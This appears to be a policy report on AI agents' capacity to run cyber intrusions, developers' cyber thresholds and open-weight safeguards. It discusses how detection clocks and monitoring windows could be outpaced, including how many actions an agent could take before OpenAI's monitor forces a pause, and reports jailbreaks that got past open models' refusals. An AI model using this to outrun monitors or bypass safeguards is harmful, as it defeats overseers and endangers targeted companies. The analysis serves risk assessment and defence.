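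Newer agents need less of this help. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that agents lost track of their work and couldn't recover from simple errors without a human, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents have since taken over AISI's company network without human help, though nobody was defending it.

### The defender's clock

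An agent also has to finish before defenders detect it and shut it out. Its task horizon doesn't show whether it can, because the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent takes.

Speed can make up for poor reliability. Suppose a skilled person needs ten hours inside a network and succeeds 90% of the time if undetected. An agent needs one hour and succeeds only 30% of the time if undetected, but can try again after a failure. If defenders have a 10% chance of detecting either intruder in any hour, and detection ends the attack, the person succeeds 31% of the time and the agent 73%. The agent loses this advantage if working faster raises its hourly chance of detection to about 40%.

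That example assumes that the risk of detection grows with time. If it grows with each action instead, working faster doesn't reduce it. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, 5,000 actions lead to detection 39% of the time, whether they take an hour or a week. An agent that needs 15,000 actions because it keeps retrying failed methods is detected 78% of the time.

An alarm doesn't remove an intruder immediately, either. If a company needs an hour to contain an attack and the agent is 40 minutes from finishing, the agent can set off an alarm and still finish. An extortionist can accept being detected at that point because they will announce the attack anyway, but a spy who sets off an alarm on the first day may lose months of access.

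At some companies, an intruder may face no time limit because nothing detects it. AISI let AI agents look for flaws in a copy of its own systems, and a basic commercial alerting product didn't flag any of their activity. At the other extreme, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a run in which an AI defender kept an AI attacker locked out for more than six hours. The attacker took over no machines, and a longer task horizon would have helped it little while it had no way in.

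Human reviews take up some of the time an attacker has before defenders respond. Nine reviews of ten minutes each add an hour and a half to an attack. That hardly matters at a company whose staff take nine days to discover an intruder, about the median in Mandiant's cases. At a company that contains intruders within an hour, the attacker would have to give up most of the reviews and rely on a more capable agent.

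### Four kinds of intrusion

In the table, "measured" means someone recorded the result, and "estimated" means the result combines recorded figures with assumptions. "Unknown" means there is no usable evidence or the only figures are guesses.

| | Exposed server | Extortion of a company | Long espionage | Supply-chain or industrial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Hours (estimated) | 10–17 hours in fast cases (measured) | Median of 122 days (measured) | 15 months for SolarWinds (measured) |
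| Workload | Up to 44 hours (measured) | 17–240 hours (estimated) | Up to 1,900 hours (estimated) | Perhaps 12,000 hours or more (unknown) |
| Longest unsplittable task | About 1 hour (estimated) | 2–8 hours (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reliability needed | 10% per server (estimated) | 20% per victim (estimated) | High, but no figure (unknown) | Unknown |
| Do current agents cover it? | Yes (measured) | Yes for the break-in, if nobody is defending (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |

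**Exposed server.** The one-hour estimate assumes a flaw that is already public and one or two steps like those in AISI's company network, which each take a human 38 minutes on average. If the attacker first has to find a new flaw, the task may take several days. The required success rate is only 10% because failed attempts cost little. Even if each attempt cost as much as all of RAND's challenges together, a success would cost about $200. JadePuffer and the attacks that the NCSC has reported since September show that agents already do this work.

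**Extortion of a company.** The range of two to eight hours runs from the average length of a milestone in AISI's network to the total for the last ten steps, which nobody has shown to be a single task. An extortion group can move on to another victim after a failure, so a 20% success rate is probably enough. By the earlier calculation, that requires a 50% horizon of about 15 hours without a reviewer, which the best models had passed by spring 2026. These estimates don't cover negotiating a ransom or getting past active defenders.

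**Long espionage.** A long intrusion may consist only of short tasks. Suppose that a spy's AI agent does a five-minute job every day for 122 days, and that any mistake exposes it. To have an 80% chance of going undetected for all 122 days, it must do each day's job correctly 99.8% of the time. That reliability on five-minute jobs requires a 50% horizon of 32 hours with a constant failure rate, 121 hours with METR's curve and about 1,650 hours with the Weibull curve.

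Even that range is probably for the wrong task, because a spy could leave a fixed daily routine to an ordinary program. An agent would be more useful when something changes, such as when the victim replaces a server or resets its passwords. Nobody has published how long it takes intruders to adapt to such changes.

Tests of lasting access give only a partial picture. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, could establish access that would persist on several machines at once. Given three tries at each of 65 tasks, they succeeded in 27.7% and 16.9% of them, respectively. Both installed something on at least one machine in 67.7% of the tasks, so they had more trouble covering all the machines than getting started. A spy may get fewer than three tries but may need only one machine. The best closed models are several months ahead of open ones.

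**Supply-chain or industrial attack.** CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. That doesn't mean any single task is long, because agents could divide the work, as the engineers who wrote Stuxnet must have done. The longest task could take a week or a year of work.

Industrial targets don't always require sophisticated attacks, either. In October and November 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets in France and elsewhere in Europe, and food spoiled. According to DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage*, factory-set passwords and controllers exposed to the internet made this possible. The work probably belongs in the table's exposed-server column, even though the damage was industrial. Sorting attacks by the harm they do will therefore give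 the wrong required horizon for cases like this.

### Can one number describe uneven abilities?

All these figures are open to the objection that an agent's ability varies by task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite later research in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of such work. If an agent can do a ten-hour exploit but not a ten-minute job that requires discretion, an average of the two is useless for predicting how it would do in an intrusion.

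The objection is right that a single horizon can mislead about a whole attack. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 70 hours for exploiting flaws but only 30 minutes for operating programs through a screen. At a slope of 0.6, it has a 94% chance of completing a three-hour exploit. If the attack also requires three hours of work in a program that doesn't accept typed commands, the agent has a 17% chance of completing that part. Someone who knew only the 70-hour figure would expect the attack to succeed, when it would probably fail.

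A better comparison would set each stage's longest task against a horizon for the same kind of work, but there is too little evidence to do that yet. AISI's and Lyptus's horizons come mostly from finding and exploiting flaws, and the published evasion scores are success rates with no human times. Even a correct horizon for staying undetected might be of little use, because the difficulty depends as much on who is watching as on how long the work takes a person.

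The table still helps in judging which new results matter. If a new model had twice the horizon on unguarded tasks, little would change for exposed servers, which agents can already attack, and it would remain unclear whether an agent could spy on a ministry for four months. A test on a company network with working defenders would provide much better evidence about extortion, even if the model's horizon hadn't changed.

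## What do AI developers' cyber thresholds require today?

OpenAI requires extra safeguards before it releases a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. If a model can break into hardened systems without human help, the safeguards must start during development. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, but in April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability.

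*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out the cyber thresholds of six members as of January 2026. None of these thresholds gives a task length, a number of human working hours or a period of calendar time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their policies since then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including xAI.

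### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level for hacking. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks without a person doing the work.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

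At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. It also requires tighter security for the model itself. At Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that count as warning signs, but the framework doesn't give them. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results, can ask experts for deeper study, and makes a recommendation based on all the evidence. The company's leadership then decides.

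OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, says that some tests can rule a level out but can't establish that a model has reached it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule a level out, it has treated the model as having reached it. This is cautious, but it makes the rating depend on how hard the available tests are. Once a model solves every task in a test, as Mythos Preview did with the longest tasks in AISI's suite, that test can't rule anything out.

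Outside the two thresholds, OpenAI comes closest to mentioning time. In the Preparedness Framework, it says it will study "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the Frontier Governance Framework, its examples for the middle of three cyber tiers include "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns, but it doesn't say how long either kind lasts. OpenAI calls the tiers measurable, but their published descriptions contain no numbers.

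### The Critical level in practice

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

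OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also responds to the Hugging Face intrusion, describes further changes. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It had also extended its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that acts once every 22 seconds, the average pace at Hugging Face, could take about 160 actions in the hour that these two periods add up to.

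OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold, which the company had previously described as a possibility. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could use the model for defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more access later. It also encrypted saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

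OpenAI stopped some of the development it had promised to halt and described many new controls, but neither August announcement identifies these controls as the standard for Critical models. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI met its own condition before continuing development. In 2025, the company also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was under way on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI's warning about Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

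The rating also depends on what "hardened" means. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Irregular tested the same model and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These statements can both be right if OpenAI uses a looser definition of "hardened" than Irregular does, but OpenAI's framework doesn't define the word.

### Anthropic restricts models without a cyber threshold

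Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has no threshold specifically for hacking. Of its four thresholds, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers AI that automates research. The policy addresses only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so even very costly hacking could fall outside it.

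In January the Frontier Model Forum still listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, and its changelog shows no change to cyber thresholds after that. The April decision to restrict Mythos Preview therefore didn't follow from a cyber threshold in this policy. It may have followed from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which was written to meet California's requirements, covers cyber offence and sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

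Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July.

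When Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again, it explained the model's safeguards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that automated classifiers sort requests about hacking into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests could help either an attacker or a defender. The system allows, monitors or blocks each request depending on its group.

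Anthropic and OpenAI both released a highly capable hacking model to the public and limited what users could do with it. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it.

Much now depends on how well the limits hold against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make a strong case that users can't reliably get around the protections, but it makes no matching recommendation for hacking. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and has published a draft scale for rating this.

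### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, including for cyber misuse. In version 3.0, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, if AI raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 3%, expected harm would rise by $200 million a year. A test of hacking skill can't measure those probabilities, so Google DeepMind would have to estimate them before applying the threshold.

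Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took effect on 17 April 2026. In an update to an older post, Google DeepMind (2025) says this version adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The company also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critic welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

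Meta's first framework described its targets in more detail than the other companies' frameworks did. One threshold was the automated takeover of a company-sized network with up-to-date patches and multi-factor authentication. Another was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could find and patch them. The zero-day threshold comes closest to an intrusion timeline because it depends on whether attackers or defenders act first, but Meta didn't specify a number of days.

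According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), that framework allowed Meta to release a model with moderate risk but required it to withhold one with high risk and stop developing one with critical risk. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework keeps cybersecurity as one of its three areas of catastrophic risk.

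### How the wording differs

The table compares the thresholds as of January 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions used here.

| Threshold | Help to a person or autonomous attack | Kind of target | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Mainly autonomous | Reasonably hardened, for whole attacks | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomous | Hardened | Not stated |
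| Anthropic | Either | Not stated | "Destructive", no figure |
| Google DeepMind | Help | Not stated | "Severe", no figure |
| Meta, company networks | Autonomous | Fully patched | Not stated |
| Amazon | Help to a moderately skilled person | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High | Help to someone of low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | "Highly disruptive or destructive", no figure |

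Whether a threshold requires full autonomy or only help to a human attacker affects which real attacks count. In Unit 42's ten-hour case, a human set the goals and chose between paths, so a threshold that required full autonomy would not have covered it. OpenAI's High level could cover it, because automation is only one of the ways a model might remove a bottleneck.

Most thresholds that cover helping attackers are about people with limited skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally say little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most harm. Microsoft is an exception, because its Critical level includes helping an expert team develop new attacks on hardened targets. State-linked groups do use AI models. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude in its campaign.

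Microsoft also comes closest to naming stages of the kill chain. A model at its Medium level can partly automate target identification and planning, but not execution. Several companies mention finding and exploiting flaws, but none sets a separate threshold for lateral movement, for instance. Anthropic's old wording, which included "hard-to-detect network intrusions", was one of the few to refer to the stage where agents remain weakest.

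OpenAI gives figures for harm, but not in its thresholds. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That dollar figure is at least 100 times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

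Neither figure fits ordinary extortion well. If AI enabled 500 extra attacks that cost $2 million each, the total damage would be $1 billion, but no single incident would come near that. OpenAI's High level, however, addresses the volume of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether thresholds should treat many small attacks by novices the same as one large attack.

### Why the thresholds contain so few numbers

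Developers mainly argue that hacking tests go out of date too quickly. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or might trigger safeguards well before a model became dangerous. The best tests also changed so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical.

Defences change too, and defenders may soon routinely use skills that few attackers have today. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends combining several kinds of evidence. It also warns that simulated networks may lack defenders.

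The drawbacks of this flexibility show in the words companies use for the amount of help that counts, such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement, and that this may make it hard to compare companies. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic calls the High cyber level vague and the Critical level extremely high. The critic worries that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work, and finds it unclear how much proof OpenAI would want that its safeguards are good enough. But the critic considers misuse for hacking relatively low-stakes when a developer can withdraw the model, since small attacks would probably attract attention before large ones.

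Developers can write more precise thresholds when they have something to measure against. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Applying these thresholds still requires judgement. Anthropic revised its threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it had been difficult to put into practice. There is still a strong case against purely qualitative cyber thresholds, because when a developer revises a number, outsiders can at least see what changed.

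Both companies also leave room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. This exception could matter soon for hacking, because the best open models are only months behind the closed ones. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

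### What the law adds

Laws now require many of these documents but leave most of the content to the companies. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe a cyber threshold. According to Anthropic, which supported the law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can face penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. The penalties give companies a reason to avoid precise thresholds, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise commitment.

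New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to define tiers of risk. METR (2025) wrote a template for a framework with such tiers, covering cyber offence and three other risks. Developers that use the template have to explain how they decide when a risk is unacceptable and which safeguards follow. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as its public summary under the code and as its framework under SB 53. It also describes how staff investigate incidents and decide which ones they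 must report to the authorities.

The American deadlines are long compared with the fastest attacks, such as the one Unit 42 timed at under 10 hours. A report that arrives after 72 hours or 15 days would often be too late to stop the attack it describes, though it could help prevent the next one.

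## How could those thresholds be set from intrusion data?

A developer can set a numerical threshold by deciding which task horizon would be dangerous and then allowing for the time it needs to build safeguards. For example, if an 80-hour horizon would be dangerous, safeguards take six months to build and horizons double every 4.7 months, work on the safeguards has to start when the horizon reaches about 33 hours. The hard part is choosing the 80-hour figure, and intrusion records can help with that. A developer can use them to estimate how much extra harm each level of AI ability would cause, or to work back from the hardest task in a real attack.

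### From a test score to expected harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt at the first approach. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, led the work. The team objects that a capability threshold doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether that is enough.

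The researchers modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

harm per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers picked the ATT&CK tactics that an attack can't do without, estimated the chance of completing each one given success at the one before, and multiplied these to get the chance that the attack succeeds.

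The researchers first give every factor a baseline value for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, based on security firms' reports, court cases and expert review. They then need indicators, which are test results that show how capable an AI system is, and they chose two benchmarks to provide them. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and the researchers ranked these by difficulty with the help of a language model.

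No data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's success rate, so the link has to come from expert judgement. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts imagined attackers with an AI system that could solve a particular task and every easier one. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Because each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts to produce the estimates for the other eight scenarios. A program repeatedly drew values from the estimates and multiplied them, which gave a range of possible harm instead of a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the same steps in general form.

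### Ransomware against a medium-sized company

The human experts worked on a scenario in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing program. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and hopes for a ransom of about $100,000.

To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the crews that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of the size considered here. Of the remaining 80, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

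They estimate that each group makes 200 attempts per year, with a range of 75 to 500, based partly on how much labour an attempt takes. In their estimate, a completed attack takes ten person-days, but half of all attempts fail after one and a quarter fail after five, so the average attempt takes a little over four.

The table multiplies the baseline values, then changes three of them to show how the calculation would account for AI. The values in the last column are invented.

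| Factor | Without AI | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 |
| Initial access | 60% | 80% |
| Execution of the attackers' code | 50% | 65% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 70% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 65% |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 80% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 30% |
| Ransom | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total ransoms per year | $6.6 million | $22.7 million |

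The total more than triples, although no single factor more than doubles. It leaves out the victims' recovery costs, which the full model includes.

In explaining their estimates, the experts said that an AI system able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help with initial access, while one that could solve the hardest might bring the success rate close to 100%. They disagreed about whether AI would create new groups, because a ransomware maker also has to accept a newcomer, and LockBit, once the most active, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. They were especially unsure about payment, since skill at hacking puzzles is weak evidence of skill at negotiation.

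To represent the AI of October 2025, the researchers converted the list of tasks solved by the best system on BountyBench into a single difficulty level. They had ranked the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the system had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The human experts hadn't seen the 14th task, so the researchers used the nearest easier task the experts had seen. The paper's text ranks that task 13th, but its table ranks it 16th. If the table is right, the estimates for "current" AI assumed a slightly stronger system than the rule allows.

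The human experts expected AI to increase harm far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Their average estimate was above the middle half of their estimates. The few highest estimates would therefore largely determine the result if a developer used the average, but would have little effect if it used the median.

Even the baseline is very uncertain. Multiplying the low estimates for the number of groups and the attempts per group gives 75 attempts a year worldwide, and multiplying the high estimates gives 20,000, though both are unlikely to be at the same extreme. One check on the number of attempts per group also looks doubtful. The researchers assume one person makes three to four successful attacks a year and multiply by ten for the group, but some of their figures are per affiliate, and an affiliate in this scenario is the whole group. Without the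 multiplication, the check would give about 35 attempts a year instead of 350.

The AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, which often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow one and so lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they don't appear to have published a revised version. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that today's risk is probably closer to the estimates for AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

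A developer could still use the method to set a threshold by choosing the increase in yearly harm that it won't accept, then finding the benchmark task at which the estimate passes that figure. Anyone who disagreed could point to the factor in the estimate they thought was wrong, which they couldn't do if the threshold were a word like "significant".

### Working back from an intrusion

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for deriving a task horizon from intrusion records, but the evidence is enough to build one in five steps.

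The developer first chooses a class of intrusion, because a single threshold can't suit attacks on both an exposed server and a ministry. Extortion of a medium-sized company is a good candidate, since it is common and security firms see many cases.

Next, the developer estimates the length of the longest task that can't be split. Security firms could help by marking each point in their timestamps where the intruder had a result that was easy to check. The longest stretch of work between two consecutive points is the estimate. Red teams could do this more accurately from their own timesheets. Until somebody does, the best available figure for extortion is the rough 2 to 8 hours from AISI's simulated company network.

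The third step is to set the reliability an attacker needs, which must at least be high enough to cover the cost of the attempts. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000. If 30% of victims pay $100,000, a completed attack earns $30,000 on average, so the attacker breaks even with a success rate of just over 3%. Under the earlier assumptions about AISI's network, that requires a 50% horizon of about five and a half hours, compared with 15 hours for a 20% success rate. Failed attempts also bring a risk of arrest, so 20% may be closer to what a careful group would want.

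In the fourth step, the developer tests its model on a cyber range with working defences. The number of runs matters because a model with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing ten runs in a row, but only a 4% chance of failing fourteen. Fourteen runs would cost about $1,200 at $85 each, which is what AISI paid for a long run with Opus 4.6.

Last, the developer revises the threshold when incident data arrive. One confirmed attack by a model below the threshold is enough to show that the threshold is too high. A year without confirmed attacks is much weaker evidence that it is too low, because safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had easier options, or investigators may not have recognised that AI was involved.

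The best models had already passed a task horizon of 15 hours by spring 2026, so by this procedure they have crossed the threshold for extortion on unguarded networks. The procedure is more useful for defended networks, where the threshold depends mostly on the fourth step.

### Allowing time for safeguards

A threshold should come before the dangerous level by as long as the safeguards take to build. If L is the level of concern in hours, m the months needed for safeguards and d the doubling time in months, then

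trigger = L / 2^(m/d)

With L = 80, m = 6 and d = 4.7, the horizon will double about 1.28 times while the developer is working, which multiplies it by 2.4. The trigger is therefore 80 / 2.4, or about 33 hours.

The 80 hours could come from the ransomware scenario, where a completed attack takes ten eight-hour person-days, although that is the work in a whole attack rather than the length of a single task. Under the same assumptions as before, an agent with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would succeed on AISI's network about two times in three. A group that accepts one success in five would need an agent with a horizon of only 15 hours, so the table includes both levels.

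| Doubling time | Trigger if 80 hours is the concern | Trigger if 15 hours is the concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 19 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 4.7 months | 33 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 8 months | 48 hours | 8.9 hours |

A 33-hour threshold is meaningful only if it specifies a success rate and a token budget, which affect when models reach it even more than the doubling time does. By a rough conversion, the best models of spring 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 70 hours with a large token budget, so they had already passed the threshold. Their 80% horizon was 14 hours, which would reach 33 hours around October 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months. With a small token budget, the 80% horizon was only two hours and, at the same rate, would not reach 33 hours until late 2027.

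Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, and a jump of that size would use up the whole six months. To prepare for another, a developer could plan for 13 months instead of six, which lowers the trigger from 33 hours to 12.

However, six months may be too pessimistic an estimate of how long safeguards take. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, though it had been preparing for models with strong hacking skills since at least December 2025. If safeguards took two months, the trigger would be a task horizon of 60 hours.

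### Open-weight models limit what safeguards can achieve

Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, most likely from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short tasks and just under seven on AISI's company network. AISI gives less weight to the second figure because it has fewer ranges than tasks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a four-month gap in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on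 Epoch AI's index. The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

| Source | Open model (weights released) | Matched the closed frontier of | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, company network | GLM-5.2 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
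| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | – | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | June 2026 | About 5 months |

The lag for general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that used this figure to set a cyber threshold would therefore underestimate how long open models take to catch up.

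Developers of closed models can monitor requests, block some and ban users. None of this works on a copy that an attacker runs privately, and anyone with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others have found the same weakness in earlier open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI set. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

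Open-weight developers can delay a release, but delays so far have been short. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

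The risk model can be used to estimate how much harm safeguards would prevent during the lag. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI, though they left it out because attackers can still get past the protections of closed models. In the invented example above, AI adds $16 million a year in ransoms. Safeguards that kept the AI from nine in ten attackers would prevent about $7 million of ransoms over a six-month lag. After that, those attackers could use an open model, so the safeguards would prevent almost no further ransoms from AI at that level.

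Safeguards would still keep attackers from using the newer closed models, which by then would be more capable. If horizons double every 4.7 months and open models lag closed ones by four to six and a half months, the best closed model has a horizon about 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as the best open one. However, the level of ability that attackers can use without restriction keeps rising as open models improve.

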